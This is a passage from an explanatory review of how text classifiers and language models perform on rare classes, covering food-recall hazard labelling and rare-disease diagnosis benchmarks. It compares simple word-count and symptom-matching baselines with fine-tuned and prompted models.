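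Under this rule, a tiny class can matter a lot. Migration makes up a tenth of the hazard term for broad categories, so a system that never identifies it cannot score above 0.95. The leaderboard gives only the combined score, with no separate figure for rare hazards, so a result of 0.82 does not mean that a system found 82% of the hazards.

### How TF-IDF with logistic regression works

The main simple baseline has two parts. Term frequency–inverse document frequency (TF-IDF) turns a text into a list of numbers by counting its words and giving more weight to words that few texts contain. Logistic regression then learns which words point to which class. Neither part needs any pretraining. In the 2024 study, Randl and colleagues applied the method as follows:

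1. Split each title into words and reduce them to their stems, so that "recalls" and "recalled" count as the same word.
2. Multiply the number of times each word occurs in the title by ln(N/n), where N is the number of training titles and n is the number that contain the word.
3. Scale the resulting vector, x, to a length of 1, so that long titles do not get larger values than short ones.
4. For each class k, learn a weight for every word (together, the vector wₖ) and a constant bₖ, and use them to calculate a probability:

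$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_k \cdot x + b_k)}}$$

5. Choose the class with the highest probability.

Suppose 4,000 of 5,000 training titles contain "recall". Each occurrence of that word then counts for ln(5,000/4,000), or 0.22. "Salmonella", in 600 titles, counts for 2.12, and "rhodamine", in one title, counts for 8.52. The method therefore suits rare hazards that have a distinctive name. It does badly when a title describes a hazard in words that were not in the training data, because it has no information about which words have similar meanings.

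### Word counts against pretrained models

Randl and colleagues compared this baseline with RoBERTa and XLM-R, pretrained language models with 125 million and 270 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on the same titles. They also tested GPT-3.5, a much larger model that they prompted with examples instead of fine-tuning, and a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that uses TF-IDF like the baseline. They called the smallest classes, which together hold about a third of the notices, "low-support". The table gives macro-F1 averaged over five splits of the data. Its results for specific hazards cover the 79 with at least four training titles and one test title.

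| Method | Hazard categories, rare | Product categories, rare | Specific hazards, common | Specific hazards, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| TF-IDF, SVM | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| RoBERTa | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| XLM-R | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.73 | not tested | not tested |

Every method tested on specific hazards did far worse on the rare ones than on the common ones. On common hazards, logistic regression and the two fine-tuned models were about level. On rare hazards, logistic regression was ahead when every class counted equally, but almost level with RoBERTa when every notice did, labelling 50% of the titles correctly compared with RoBERTa's 49%. Its advantage must therefore come from the smallest of the rare classes.

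The evidence on products is weaker because RoBERTa's training failed to make progress on some splits. Its score on rare product categories averaged 0.26 but reached 0.48 on its best split, close to the average for logistic regression. Part of the gap between the two models' averages comes from unstable training and would probably shrink with more careful tuning. The researchers also used no remedy for the imbalance, such as class weighting or extra examples, because they wanted to show its effect.

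GPT-3.5, a large pretrained model, matched the word-count SVM on rare hazard categories and clearly beat it on rare product categories. For each category, its prompt contained the two training titles most similar to the one being classified. Examples of all 261 specific hazards would not fit within the model's limit of 4,096 tokens (word pieces), but newer models accept much longer prompts.

The scoring made GPT-3.5 look slightly worse than it was, because Randl and colleagues accepted only exact matches with a label. In their tests on specific hazards, the model sometimes correctly answered that a title mentioned no hazard, or named both *Salmonella* and *Listeria* when the title mentioned both but the label listed only one. These answers counted as errors, although an inspector might find them more useful than a confident guess.

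### The 2025 contest

The contest drew about 260 participants, and the official ranking covers the teams that submitted a paper describing their system. The organisers' baselines included BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, and TF-IDF with logistic regression.

| System | Broad categories | Specific labels |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, logistic regression | 0.498 | 0.183 |
| BERT | 0.667 | 0.165 |
| Winning team | 0.8223 | 0.5473 |

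BERT was well ahead on broad categories but slightly behind on specific labels. A plausible reason is that the specific labels had fewer training examples each. The 5,082 training notices average about 500 per hazard category, but only 19 per specific hazard and 4 per specific product. In the 2024 study, Randl and colleagues suggested that fine-tuned language models need more examples per class than the older methods do.

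This reversal is weak evidence, though. The lead on specific labels is only 0.018 on a single test set, whereas in the 2024 study logistic regression had a higher macro-F1 than RoBERTa on both hazard categories (0.55 against 0.51) and specific hazards (0.41 against 0.36). Both baselines also score too low on the contest's specific labels to be much use there on their own.

The baselines used only titles, which average 88 characters, while the winning teams also used the full texts, which average 2,329, so the gap between their scores cannot be attributed to better models alone. Teams that combined title and text tended to score higher than teams that used only one, but Randl and colleagues note that too few teams relied on titles alone for a firm conclusion.

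### What the leading teams did

Four teams took the top three places in the two parts of the contest. All of them did something to help the rare classes.

| Team | Place, broad / specific | Help for rare classes | How it chose a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anastasia | 1st / 21st | Paraphrases written by Gemini 2.0 Flash; weighted loss | Weighted vote of several fine-tuned models |
| MyMy | 2nd / 2nd | Paraphrases that drew on medical abstracts and papers; weighted loss | Combined predictions of three kinds of fine-tuned model |
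| SRCB | 3rd / 1st | New notices that combined two real ones from the same class | BERT shortened the list of labels, then a large language model chose |
| PATeam | 4th / 3rd | Artificial data points for classes with fewer than five notices | Vote of five fine-tuned Phi-4 models |

A team can make extra examples by giving a language model one or two real notices from a rare class, asking for a new version, and adding the result to the training data under the same label. The new version may describe the hazard in different words, which helps a classifier that would otherwise have seen only one way of describing it. But twenty paraphrases of one recall all describe the same incident, and a paraphrase that omits or changes the hazard ends up with the wrong label. MyMy used language models to filter its generated notices for relevance.

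A weighted loss makes errors on rare classes count for more during training, and an ensemble combines the predictions of several models. Across the contest, teams that used artificial examples scored higher on average than teams that did not, and ensembles scored higher than single models. Randl and colleagues conclude that examples written by language models can be highly effective for rare classes.

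These are correlations across teams. The leading teams typically combined extra examples with full texts, ensembles and larger models, so the averages do not show which of these raised the scores. An ablation, in which a team removes or changes one part of its system and keeps the rest the same, would isolate that part's effect.

The contest paper describes one ablation among the leading teams, and it did not test rare-class examples. PATeam found that predicting the broad category first, then using it to predict the specific label, worked better than treating the two tasks separately. Across all teams, however, separate treatment scored higher. A method can therefore help one system even when the teams that use it score lower on average. Likewise, artificial examples might not help a given system even if the teams that use them score higher on average. Anastasia also compared joint and separate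 training, but it changed how it balanced the classes at the same time.

*BrightCookies at SemEval-2025 Task 9* (2025) describes a better way to test extra examples. The team tried several ways of altering text from rare classes, running its models with and without each one, and entered the versions that did best in its own tests. These entries placed 15th of 27 on broad categories and 11th of 26 on specific labels.

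The best scores were about equal for three types of transformer, the kind of neural network behind all these language models, and no type won consistently. Encoder-only models such as BERT turn a text into numbers for a classifier, decoder-only models such as Llama generate text, and encoder-decoder models combine both parts. Most teams used encoder-only models, so the contest did not thoroughly test the other two types. Small differences between teams are not very meaningful, because the organisers released the test notices without labels at the start and found that some participants had used several accounts to get around the limit of one final submission.

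### Why migration notices became chemical ones

Systems labelled migration notices as chemical hazards in 90% of cases. The English data contains only four migration notices, so this figure reflects many systems making the same mistake on at most four test notices. That is good evidence that the systems share an error, but too few notices to show reliably how they would label migration notices in general.

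Rarity and similarity probably cause these errors together. Migration is a kind of chemical contamination, so the two categories would be hard to separate even with plenty of examples. If rarity were the only problem, the errors would more likely fall in the two largest categories, allergens and biological hazards. But similarity alone does not explain why the errors fall so heavily in the chemical category. When two classes overlap and one is much larger, a classifier makes fewer training errors by choosing the larger one whenever it is unsure.

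The systems made different errors on other rare categories. They labelled 40% of honey and royal jelly notices as meat, egg and dairy products, the largest product category. They correctly classified about half of the notices on food additives and flavourings and divided most of the rest among fraud, allergens and a catch-all category for other hazards. Some notices were misclassified by every system, perhaps because the text lacks the necessary information, and more examples would not fix those errors.

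Researchers could separate the two causes by varying the number of migration notices in training. The multilingual set has ten more, all in German, which is enough for a small version of this experiment. If the error remained after many more examples, it would make more sense to merge the two categories or pass uncertain cases to a person than to collect more notices.

### Letting a simple classifier shorten the list

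Randl and colleagues also proposed conformal in-context learning, or CICLe, which combines a simple classifier based on word counts with a large language model. The classifier rules out unlikely classes, and the language model chooses among the rest.

1. Train TF-IDF with logistic regression on labelled notices, and set aside N others for calibration.
2. For each calibration notice, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. A high value means the classifier did badly.
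3. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α, and find the cutoff q, which is the value in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when the values are in increasing order.
4. For a new notice, keep every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If one class remains, return it. If several remain, prompt the language model with the two most similar training notices from each and let it choose. If none remains, return the classifier's most probable class.

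With 99 calibration notices and α = 0.05, the cutoff is the 95th smallest value. If that value is 0.92, every class with a probability of at least 8% stays on the list. For a notice with probabilities of 55% for chemical, 10% for migration and 4% for fraud, logistic regression alone would answer "chemical", but here the language model would choose between chemical and migration.

If new notices resemble the calibration notices, the list will contain the correct class at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds on average over all notices, not for each class. If rare hazards make up 5% of notices, the list could omit the correct class for every one of them and still meet the target. Randl and colleagues mention a variant, Mondrian conformal prediction, that gives a guarantee for each class, but they did not use it. It would also need calibration notices from every class, and the rarest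 hazards have very few.

In a test with GPT-3.5 on one split of the data, CICLe raised macro-F1 on specific hazards from 0.37 to 0.42. Logistic regression had mislabeled 176 of the 505 titles about rare hazards as one of the three most common hazards, and CICLe reduced this to 44. However, a simpler prompt that used the ten most similar training titles and no classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.44.

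On hazard categories, macro-F1 rose only from 0.55 to 0.56, because recall improved but precision fell. The share of rare-category titles that received some rare label rose from 62% to 76%. The number of common-category titles that wrongly received one also rose, from 42 to 108, so the share of rare labels that went to rare-category titles fell from 88% to 78%. The study's F1 scores for rare classes don't count these false alarms, because the researchers calculated the scores only on notices whose true class was rare.

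*Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (Pantelidis, Randl and Henriksson, 2025) later tested CICLe on four other datasets, comparing it with ordinary prompts that contained two examples of every class. The table gives macro-F1 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, averaged over several training set sizes. For ordinary prompts, it gives the result from the best of three ways to select the examples.

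| Dataset | Classes | Logistic regression | Best ordinary prompt | CICLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (balanced) | 4 | 0.808 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Yahoo Answers (balanced) | 10 | 0.333 | 0.627 | 0.626 |
| DBpedia (balanced) | 14 | 0.901 | 0.991 | 0.960 |
| GoEmotions (imbalanced) | 27 | 0.139 | 0.286 | 0.326 |

CICLe had its clearest advantage on GoEmotions, a set of short online comments labelled by emotion and the only imbalanced dataset of the four. Pantelidis and colleagues take this as a sign that the method suits imbalanced data. But GoEmotions also has the most classes and the shortest texts, and either could explain why a shorter list helps. The paper also gives no separate scores for rare emotions. Removing examples from some classes of a balanced dataset would be a more direct test.

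DBpedia shows a drawback of CICLe. Its shortened list of classes is a theoretical reason for it to do worse than ordinary prompting, although Pantelidis and colleagues write that there is none. When the list omits the correct class, the language model can't choose it. With α = 0.05, this can happen in about 5% of cases, which is a lot on a dataset where the model scores 0.99 without the shortened list.

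### Rare types of software weakness

A study of security flaws shows how much a common class can inflate a score. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) asked eight models, without giving them labelled examples, to name the broad family of weakness behind flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Many of the models were small, and all were from 2025 or earlier.

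On flaws from 2025, the model with the best overall accuracy was right in 61.0% of cases. Always naming the most common of the five families would have been right in 60.2%. When each family counted equally, a different model had the highest score, 23.8%, and always naming the most common family would have scored 20%. Zibaeirad and Vieira did not try a simple trained classifier on this task, so their study doesn't show whether word counts would do better on the rare families.

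After fine-tuning on a dataset that labels only five specific types of weakness, three models identified those types 27 to 33 percentage points more often on older flaws but did no better on other types. The models were tested on the same flaws before and after training, but only 15 of those flaws belonged to the five types.

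## Rare diseases: how diagnostic accuracy changes with prevalence

Doctors usually call a disease rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 such diseases together affect over 300 million people. Patients often wait four to eight years for a diagnosis, partly because few doctors have seen a case like theirs. Language models can be trained on far more case reports than any doctor could read, so researchers hope they will recognise diseases that doctors miss.

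"Ultra-rare" often describes a disease that affects fewer than 1 in a million people. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any disease that affects fewer than 1 in 100,000, and calls more common ones "less rare". Both terms describe how common a disease is among patients, not how often it appears in pretraining data.

### From a patient to a list of findings

Many tests of diagnostic software replace the doctor's notes with terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary of about 18,000 abnormalities arranged from general to specific. "Absence seizure", for example, comes under "seizure". In Jiang and colleagues' test, a case goes through these steps:

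1. A curator lists the patient's findings as HPO terms and records the confirmed diagnosis.
2. The language model receives the terms and names the five most likely diseases, in order.
3. A matching program links each name to the closest entry in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases.
4. The answer counts as correct if the first entry is the confirmed diagnosis.

Recall@1 is the share of cases with the correct diagnosis in first place, and Recall@5 is the share with it among the first five. Curators list each patient's findings after the diagnosis is known, so these lists are probably more complete than any a doctor could write at a first visit.

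### Accuracy on less rare and ultra-rare diseases

Jiang and colleagues drew 2,000 cases at random from the Phenopacket Store, a public collection of 10,374 patient records. They grouped the cases by the prevalence that Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases, gives for each diagnosis. The diagnosis was ultra-rare in 939 cases. The table shows Recall@1 for some of the models.

| Model | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
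|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |

None of the eight open models tested, all small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, scored above 4.6% on ultra-rare diseases. Seven of them scored between 33% and 41% on less rare diseases. The eighth, Yi, did badly on both, so its low score on ultra-rare diseases is little evidence about the effect of rarity.

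The small models usually left the correct disease off the list. Llama-3.1-8B included it among its five suggestions in 43.2% of less rare cases but only 8.4% of ultra-rare ones.

Accuracy also falls steeply within the ultra-rare group. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, another of the small models, scored 45.8% on diseases that affect 1 to 9 people per 100,000, 18.2% on those that affect 1 to 9 per million, and 0.4% on those that affect fewer than 1 per million. Its average for the ultra-rare group was 4.3%, but these percentages imply that about 36 of its 39 correct diagnoses in that group were of diseases that affect 1 to 9 people per million. It was right in only about 3 of the 703 cases of the rarest diseases.

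Orphanet gives a prevalence for only 372 of the 780 diseases in the collection, and the models did nearly as badly on the other 408 as on the ultra-rare ones. If Jiang and colleagues had put those 408 in the less rare group, that group's typical score would have been about 19% instead of about 40%, and the gap between the groups would have looked much smaller.

### What larger models change

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, scored the same as Qwen2.5-14B on less rare diseases but almost four times as high on ultra-rare ones. A test with only less rare diseases would not have shown this difference. The two models differ in age, developer and training data as well as size, so the comparison does not show that size caused the improvement.

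Comparisons within one family of models isolate the effect of size better, and they show smaller gains. OpenBioLLM, a medical model, comes in two sizes with the same training recipe. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 3.6% on ultra-rare diseases and 36.5% on less rare ones, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 6.7% and 40.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 2.8 points higher than V4-Flash on ultra-rare diseases and 7.7 points higher on less rare ones. In both families the larger model did better on both groups of diseases, but the gap between the groups grew in percentage points.

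Medical training did not reliably help either. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of specialisation by comparing OpenBioLLM-8B with a general model, Llama-3.1-8B. OpenBioLLM-8B scored one point lower on ultra-rare diseases.

The benefit of reasoning is smaller than the table suggests. With reasoning on, V4-Pro returned a usable answer for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and the other 90 were harder than average. On the 849 cases with usable answers in both settings, reasoning added 1.9 points, half the difference in the table. If the 90 missing answers counted as wrong, the score with reasoning would be about 20%.

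### A few famous diseases account for much of the gap

The less rare group in the full collection has 1,167 cases but only 81 diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1, which causes tumours along the nerves, accounts for 405 of those cases, and the five most frequent diseases account for about 60%. A model that recognised only neurofibromatosis type 1 would score 35% on this group.

Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy for each disease and averaged over diseases, as macro-F1 does over classes. The small models' typical score on less rare diseases dropped from about 40% to about 10%. Their scores on ultra-rare diseases hardly changed, at 1.3% to 4.9%, because no single disease dominates that group. On this measure, accuracy is 2 to 6 times higher for less rare diseases than for ultra-rare ones, instead of 9 to 25 times higher.

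The per-disease figure better indicates how many diseases a model can recognise. The per-case figure would be more relevant to a clinic that saw the same mix of patients as the collection, but that mix reflects which cases researchers published and which of those a curator added.

### Scoring, difficulty and exposure

Part of the remaining gap could come from the program that matches disease names to OMIM. Jiang and colleagues tested it on synonyms it had not been given, and it found the right entry for 49.9% of the less rare diseases and 39.6% of the ultra-rare ones. If it missed correct answers as often in the main test, it would exaggerate the fall in accuracy by a factor of about 1.3. That is small compared with the more than eightfold fall in Llama's per-case accuracy, but it matters more for the models whose per-disease accuracy only halves.

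Confusion between closely related diseases explains few of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on ultra-rare cases. Such confusion would still point the doctor towards the right genetic test. Of 923 wrong answers checked, however, only 7.2% named a disease with the same causative gene or from the same Orphanet disorder. Another 5.4% were in the same medical category, and almost all the rest were unrelated to the true diagnosis.

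The lists of findings seem to contain useful evidence, because symptom-matching software does better than the small models on the same ultra-rare cases. Some of its lead may come from overlap between those cases and its reference data.

Across seven models, average per-disease accuracy was 0.159 higher for less rare diseases than for ultra-rare ones. To test whether exposure in pretraining explains this gap, the researchers used the number of cases of each disease in the Phenopacket Store as a stand-in for its frequency in the training data. When they compared only diseases with the same number of cases, the gap was 0.151, or 95% of the original.

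Jiang and colleagues also paired each less rare disease with the ultra-rare disease closest to it in number of cases. The gap among these pairs was 0.169, but only 13 pairs were close enough to use, and a sample that small can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.12 or more. They conclude that these checks limit how much exposure could explain but don't show that prevalence has an effect of its own.

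Even that conclusion depends on a rough measure of exposure. The largest ultra-rare disease in the collection has about 460 cases, more than neurofibromatosis, but it is unlikely to appear more often in general text. Adjusting for a rough measure removes only part of exposure's effect, so any remaining gap may still come from exposure.

Prevalence, fame and exposure are hard to separate because each tends to increase the others. A disease with more patients produces more case reports, textbook chapters and patient websites, which add to the pretraining data. Its typical signs also become better known, which can make new cases easier to recognise. A clean test of their separate effects would need many diseases that break this pattern, such as progeria, which makes children appear to age rapidly and is famous despite affecting far fewer than one person in a million.

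*RareArena*, a much larger test, points more towards exposure. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built it from case reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. Its two tasks are screening, where the model receives the case as it stood before the confirmatory tests, and confirmation, where it receives the complete information.

| Task | Cases | Diseases | GPT-4o, Recall@1 | GPT-4o, Recall@5 |
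|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 49,760 | 4,597 | 33.1% | 56.9% |
| Confirmation | 22,901 | 3,522 | 64.2% | 85.9% |

According to Jiang and colleagues, the RareArena study found no decline in accuracy as diseases became rarer. Accuracy instead varied with how often a disease is mentioned in PubMed, an index of medical papers. Jiang and colleagues reply that every RareArena case comes from the kind of literature used to train the models, so the number of available cases no longer depends on the number of patients.

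That is good reason not to expect the two studies to agree, but it also supports the exposure explanation. If ultra-rare diseases are no harder to diagnose when their cases come from a well-covered literature, the number of patients probably does not itself affect the model's accuracy. The result also fits Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, in which removing documents about a fact lowered accuracy on it. Neither RareArena nor the Phenopacket Store study varied the training data, though, so the cause remains uncertain.

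RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on RareArena, gives some further evidence. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was fine-tuned on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. On screening, RaDaR led the next best open model by 1.07 points for diseases that affect 1 to 5 people per 10,000, and by 6.90 points for those that affect around 1 per million.

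We would expect this if extra examples help most where a model has had few. But besides having more examples, RaDaR had the advantage that its training and test cases came from the same source. On confirmation, where the decisive evidence is in the text, it did not lead in every prevalence group.

### One common and one rare disease compared

*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) compared how four Chinese models from early 2025 or before diagnosed a rare disease and a common one. Each model diagnosed 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage in several parts of the body. For each case, the model made a first guess from the patient's history and a final diagnosis after receiving further test results.

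| Model | COPD, first guess | COPD, final | Polychondritis, first guess | Polychondritis, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Doubao 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 36% | 79% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 89% | 93% | 11% | 25% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 89% | 82% | 7% | 29% |

Every model did worse on the rare disease at both stages. The low scores for first guesses are partly excusable, because many common illnesses cause similar early symptoms and a doctor would reasonably suspect those first. Half the patients in this evaluation had relapsing polychondritis, whereas hardly any do in an ordinary clinic. The final scores are more worrying, because the models had the test results by then.

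The four models' results differed much more on polychondritis, the rare disease, than on COPD, the common one. Kimi matched DeepSeek on COPD but correctly diagnosed only 7 of the 28 polychondritis cases, compared with DeepSeek's 20. Good COPD results alone would have been a poor basis for choosing between the models.

The researchers also classified the 61 errors behind the model's 55 wrong final diagnoses in polychondritis cases. In 9 of the errors, the model noted signs of the rare disease but still diagnosed a common one. In 21, it failed to account for negative findings that should have ruled out its answer. Bias toward common diseases therefore seems to be only part of the problem, although a model's written explanation may not show how it reached its answer.

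The study includes only one common disease and one rare one, so its results cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. COPD mainly affects the lungs and has clear diagnostic criteria, whereas polychondritis requires the model to connect signs from several organs, which would be harder even if the disease were common.

### How the choice of test changes the score

Accuracy can vary more between tests than between models. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues pooled 19 results from 15 studies, covering 39,529 cases. Average Recall@1, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was ranked first, was 43.3%, but the studies varied so much that this average is a poor guide to accuracy in any particular use.

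The six results on RareBench, a collection of several smaller sets of rare-disease cases, averaged 52.0%. The two on the Phenopacket Store averaged 21.7%. Ultra-rare diseases, here meaning those that affect fewer than 1 in a million, make up 29.3% of the diseases in RareBench and 52.8% of those in the Phenopacket Store. (The second figure is less certain, because the researchers could link only about half of the Phenopacket Store's diseases to Orphanet.)

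The Phenopacket Store's larger share of ultra-rare diseases cannot explain the whole difference in accuracy. Suppose a model got every ultra-rare case wrong and every other case right. It would score 70.7% on RareBench and 47.2% on the Phenopacket Store, a difference of 23.5 points, but the actual difference is 30.3. If the model's accuracy were 35 points lower on ultra-rare diseases than on others, which is more realistic, the larger share would account for only about 8 points. This calculation is approximate because the published shares count diseases, not cases.

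Some of the difference arises because several of the RareBench results are for systems with added tools or retrieval. The best models without such help scored 32% to 46% on RareBench and 20% to 24% on the Phenopacket Store, a smaller but still large gap.

Models can also score very differently on two tests with almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases. Ultra-rare diseases make up 30.1% of MAC Medline, a set of published case reports, and 29.3% of RareBench, yet models score only 16% to 20% on MAC Medline. MAC Medline has one case for each of its 301 diseases, while one part of RareBench has 624 cases of 74 diseases. A few recognisable diseases can raise the score on a test that repeats them, as in the less rare group of the Phenopacket Store.

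Nguyen, Yang and colleagues rated all 19 results at high risk of bias. Their rule gives this rating to any result with a serious problem in at least one of seven areas, so it does not distinguish weak studies from very weak ones. The most common concern, affecting 18 of the 19, was leakage, meaning that the test cases or their diagnoses may also have been in the models' training data. None of the studies tested a model on new patients as they arrived.

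Leakage normally makes scores too high. It could also widen the gap between common and rare diseases if well-known cases have been copied more widely online. It is less likely to explain very low scores, such as the small models' results on ultra-rare diseases, which may be even lower on unpublished cases.

A fine-tuned model's score can depend heavily on which diseases were in its labelled training data. MINT, one such model in the meta-analysis, scored 47.6% on diseases in its training set and 7.0% on other diseases. A system with retrieval scored 13.8% on the diseases missing from MINT's training set. Those diseases may have been harder for other reasons too, but fine-tuning clearly did not give MINT a general ability to diagnose unfamiliar ones.

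### Published cases and hospital notes

Case reports usually include only the findings that matter, whereas hospital notes record irrelevant ones too. To test models on hospital notes, *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 1,000 patients in MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. Software found possible rare diseases in 223 patients, and four medical students confirmed the disease in 145 of those. The software also converted each patient's discharge summary into HPO terms, giving an average of 128 findings per patient, about ten times as many as in some earlier tests.

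Llama 3.3 70B, the best of five open models, ranked the correct diagnosis first for 20.3% of the 192 diseases these patients had. It included the correct diagnosis among its ten suggestions in 40.1% of cases. OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training, ranked it first for 9.5%.

The test has no common diseases for comparison, so these scores do not show how much rarity itself affects accuracy. The test may also be harder than an ordinary diagnosis. The students confirmed that each patient had the rare disease, but it was not necessarily the reason for the hospital stay or the cause of most of the 128 findings. The models did better when a patient's findings closely matched the disease's documented signs, so typical cases were easier regardless of how common the disease was.

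Reducing a patient to coded findings also removes information. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested RaDaR on the same patients from three Chinese hospitals, with and without this reduction, and measured Recall@5.

| Hospital | Full notes | Coded findings only |
|---|---|---|
| Peking Union Medical College Hospital | 66.9% | 35.1% |
| Xuanwu Hospital | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| Xijing Hospital | 84.1% | 55.6% |

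The comparison uses the same patients and the same model, so differences in rarity cannot explain the drop. Some of the drop may occur because RaDaR was trained on ordinary text and so handles lists of terms less well. Llama 3.3 reached a Recall@5 of 35.9% on MIMIC-RD's coded findings, which is within the range of RaDaR's scores on coded findings. The format may therefore contribute as much to the low scores on MIMIC-RD as the complexity of hospital patients does.

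Losing a few distinctive findings can also greatly reduce accuracy. As a deliberate worst case, Jiang and colleagues removed the 30% most informative findings from each patient's list. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's Recall@1 on ultra-rare diseases, with reasoning off, fell from 18.6% to 5.6%. A doctor may be missing these findings early in an illness, before specialist tests.

### Tests of more recent frontier models

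Results broken down by disease prevalence are hard to find for the strongest models of late 2026. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, where they tested GPT-5.4 without tools as a baseline for their own system. GPT-5.4 scored 35.1% on LIRICAL, a set of 370 published cases, about 45% of which involve ultra-rare diseases, and 22.9% on 873 cases from the Phenopacket Store.

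The Phenopacket Store score is within the 20% to 24% range that the earlier meta-analysis gives for the best unaided models, most of which are much older. The samples and scoring methods differ, so there may still have been progress, but the similar scores are a reason not to assume that a newer general model has solved the problem.

GPT-5.4 did worst, at 10.7%, on diseases that the researchers could not link to Orphanet. They treat these as a proxy for newly described or poorly indexed diseases. Such diseases may have little written about them however many people they affect, so this result fits the exposure explanation at least as well as the prevalence one.

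GPT-5.3 without tools ranked the correct diagnosis first in 16.7% of 515 real cases from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme that accepts only patients whose illness other doctors and standard medical tests could not explain. The low score therefore reflects the difficulty of these cases as well as the rarity of the diseases.

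## Rare diseases: symptom-matching software, added tools and deferral to a doctor

A language model can suggest a disease only if it learned enough about that disease in training. Symptom-matching software compares the patient with a curated description of every disease in a database, so one good description of a disease can be enough, no matter how few patients have it. Diagnostic laboratories use such software widely, so it is the obvious simple baseline for rare diseases.

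### How the software ranks diseases

The descriptions come from a public resource that lists the known findings for each disease as HPO terms, along with the publications that support them. Jiang and colleagues built a plain overlap method that compares a patient with the profiles of 8,553 genetic diseases:

1. Add the broader terms above each finding, so that "absence seizure" also counts as "seizure".
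2. Give each finding t a weight, called its information content, which is higher if fewer diseases cause it.
3. For each disease d, add up the weights of the findings that appear in both its profile and the patient's list.
4. Rank the diseases by their totals.

$$\text{weight}(t) = \ln\frac{N}{n_t} \qquad \text{score}(d) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{patient} \,\cap\, d} \text{weight}(t)$$

Here N is the number of diseases and nₜ is the number whose profile includes the finding. TF-IDF gives extra weight to rare words in food recall notices in the same way.

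Suppose that 2,000 of 8,000 diseases cause seizures (weight 1.4), 1,600 cause short stature (1.6) and 40 cause broad thumbs (5.3). A patient with all three findings would get these scores:

| Disease | Findings shared with the patient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Seizures, broad thumbs | 6.7 |
| B | Broad thumbs | 5.3 |
| C | Seizures, short stature | 3.0 |

Disease B ranks above disease C even though it shares only one finding with the patient, because so few diseases cause broad thumbs.

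Exomiser, a more elaborate and widely used program, can read a patient's genome, discard genetic variants that are common or probably harmless, and rank the remaining genes. The ranking depends on how well the patient's findings match the diseases linked to each gene, the effects of the same gene in animals, and the genes it interacts with. Researchers who compare Exomiser with language models usually run it on the findings alone.

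### Exomiser against language models

In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) gave Exomiser and seven language models the findings from 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases. The table shows how often each ranked the correct diagnosis first, in the top three and in the top ten.

| System | First | Top 3 | Top 10 |
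|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, findings only | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview, the best language model | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B, the best medical model | 19% | 28% | 31% |

Exomiser beats o1-preview by 12 points when only the first answer counts, and by 22 points when the right disease can appear anywhere in the top ten. In most cases o1-preview's top ten did not include the right disease, so poor ordering is not its main problem.

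A program scored the answers, which avoided disagreement between human scorers. In an earlier evaluation of language models on published cases, two human scorers agreed on only 66% of the scores. The program also accepted the name of a closely related group, such as Bardet-Biedl syndrome for one of its genetic forms, because no system had the genetic data needed to tell the forms apart. Some of the researchers had helped develop Exomiser.

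OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, and GPT-5.4's score of 22.9% on cases from the same collection suggests that newer general models have not clearly closed the gap on this kind of case. Specialised models have come closer. Chen and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model, RaDaR, on Reese and colleagues' cases. It put the correct disease in its top five 48.2% of the time, more often than any symptom-matching program they ran. Under Reese and colleagues' scoring, Exomiser's top-five figure must lie between 46.3% and 58.5%, so RaDaR's lead over it may depend on the scoring.

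### The comparison on ultra-rare diseases

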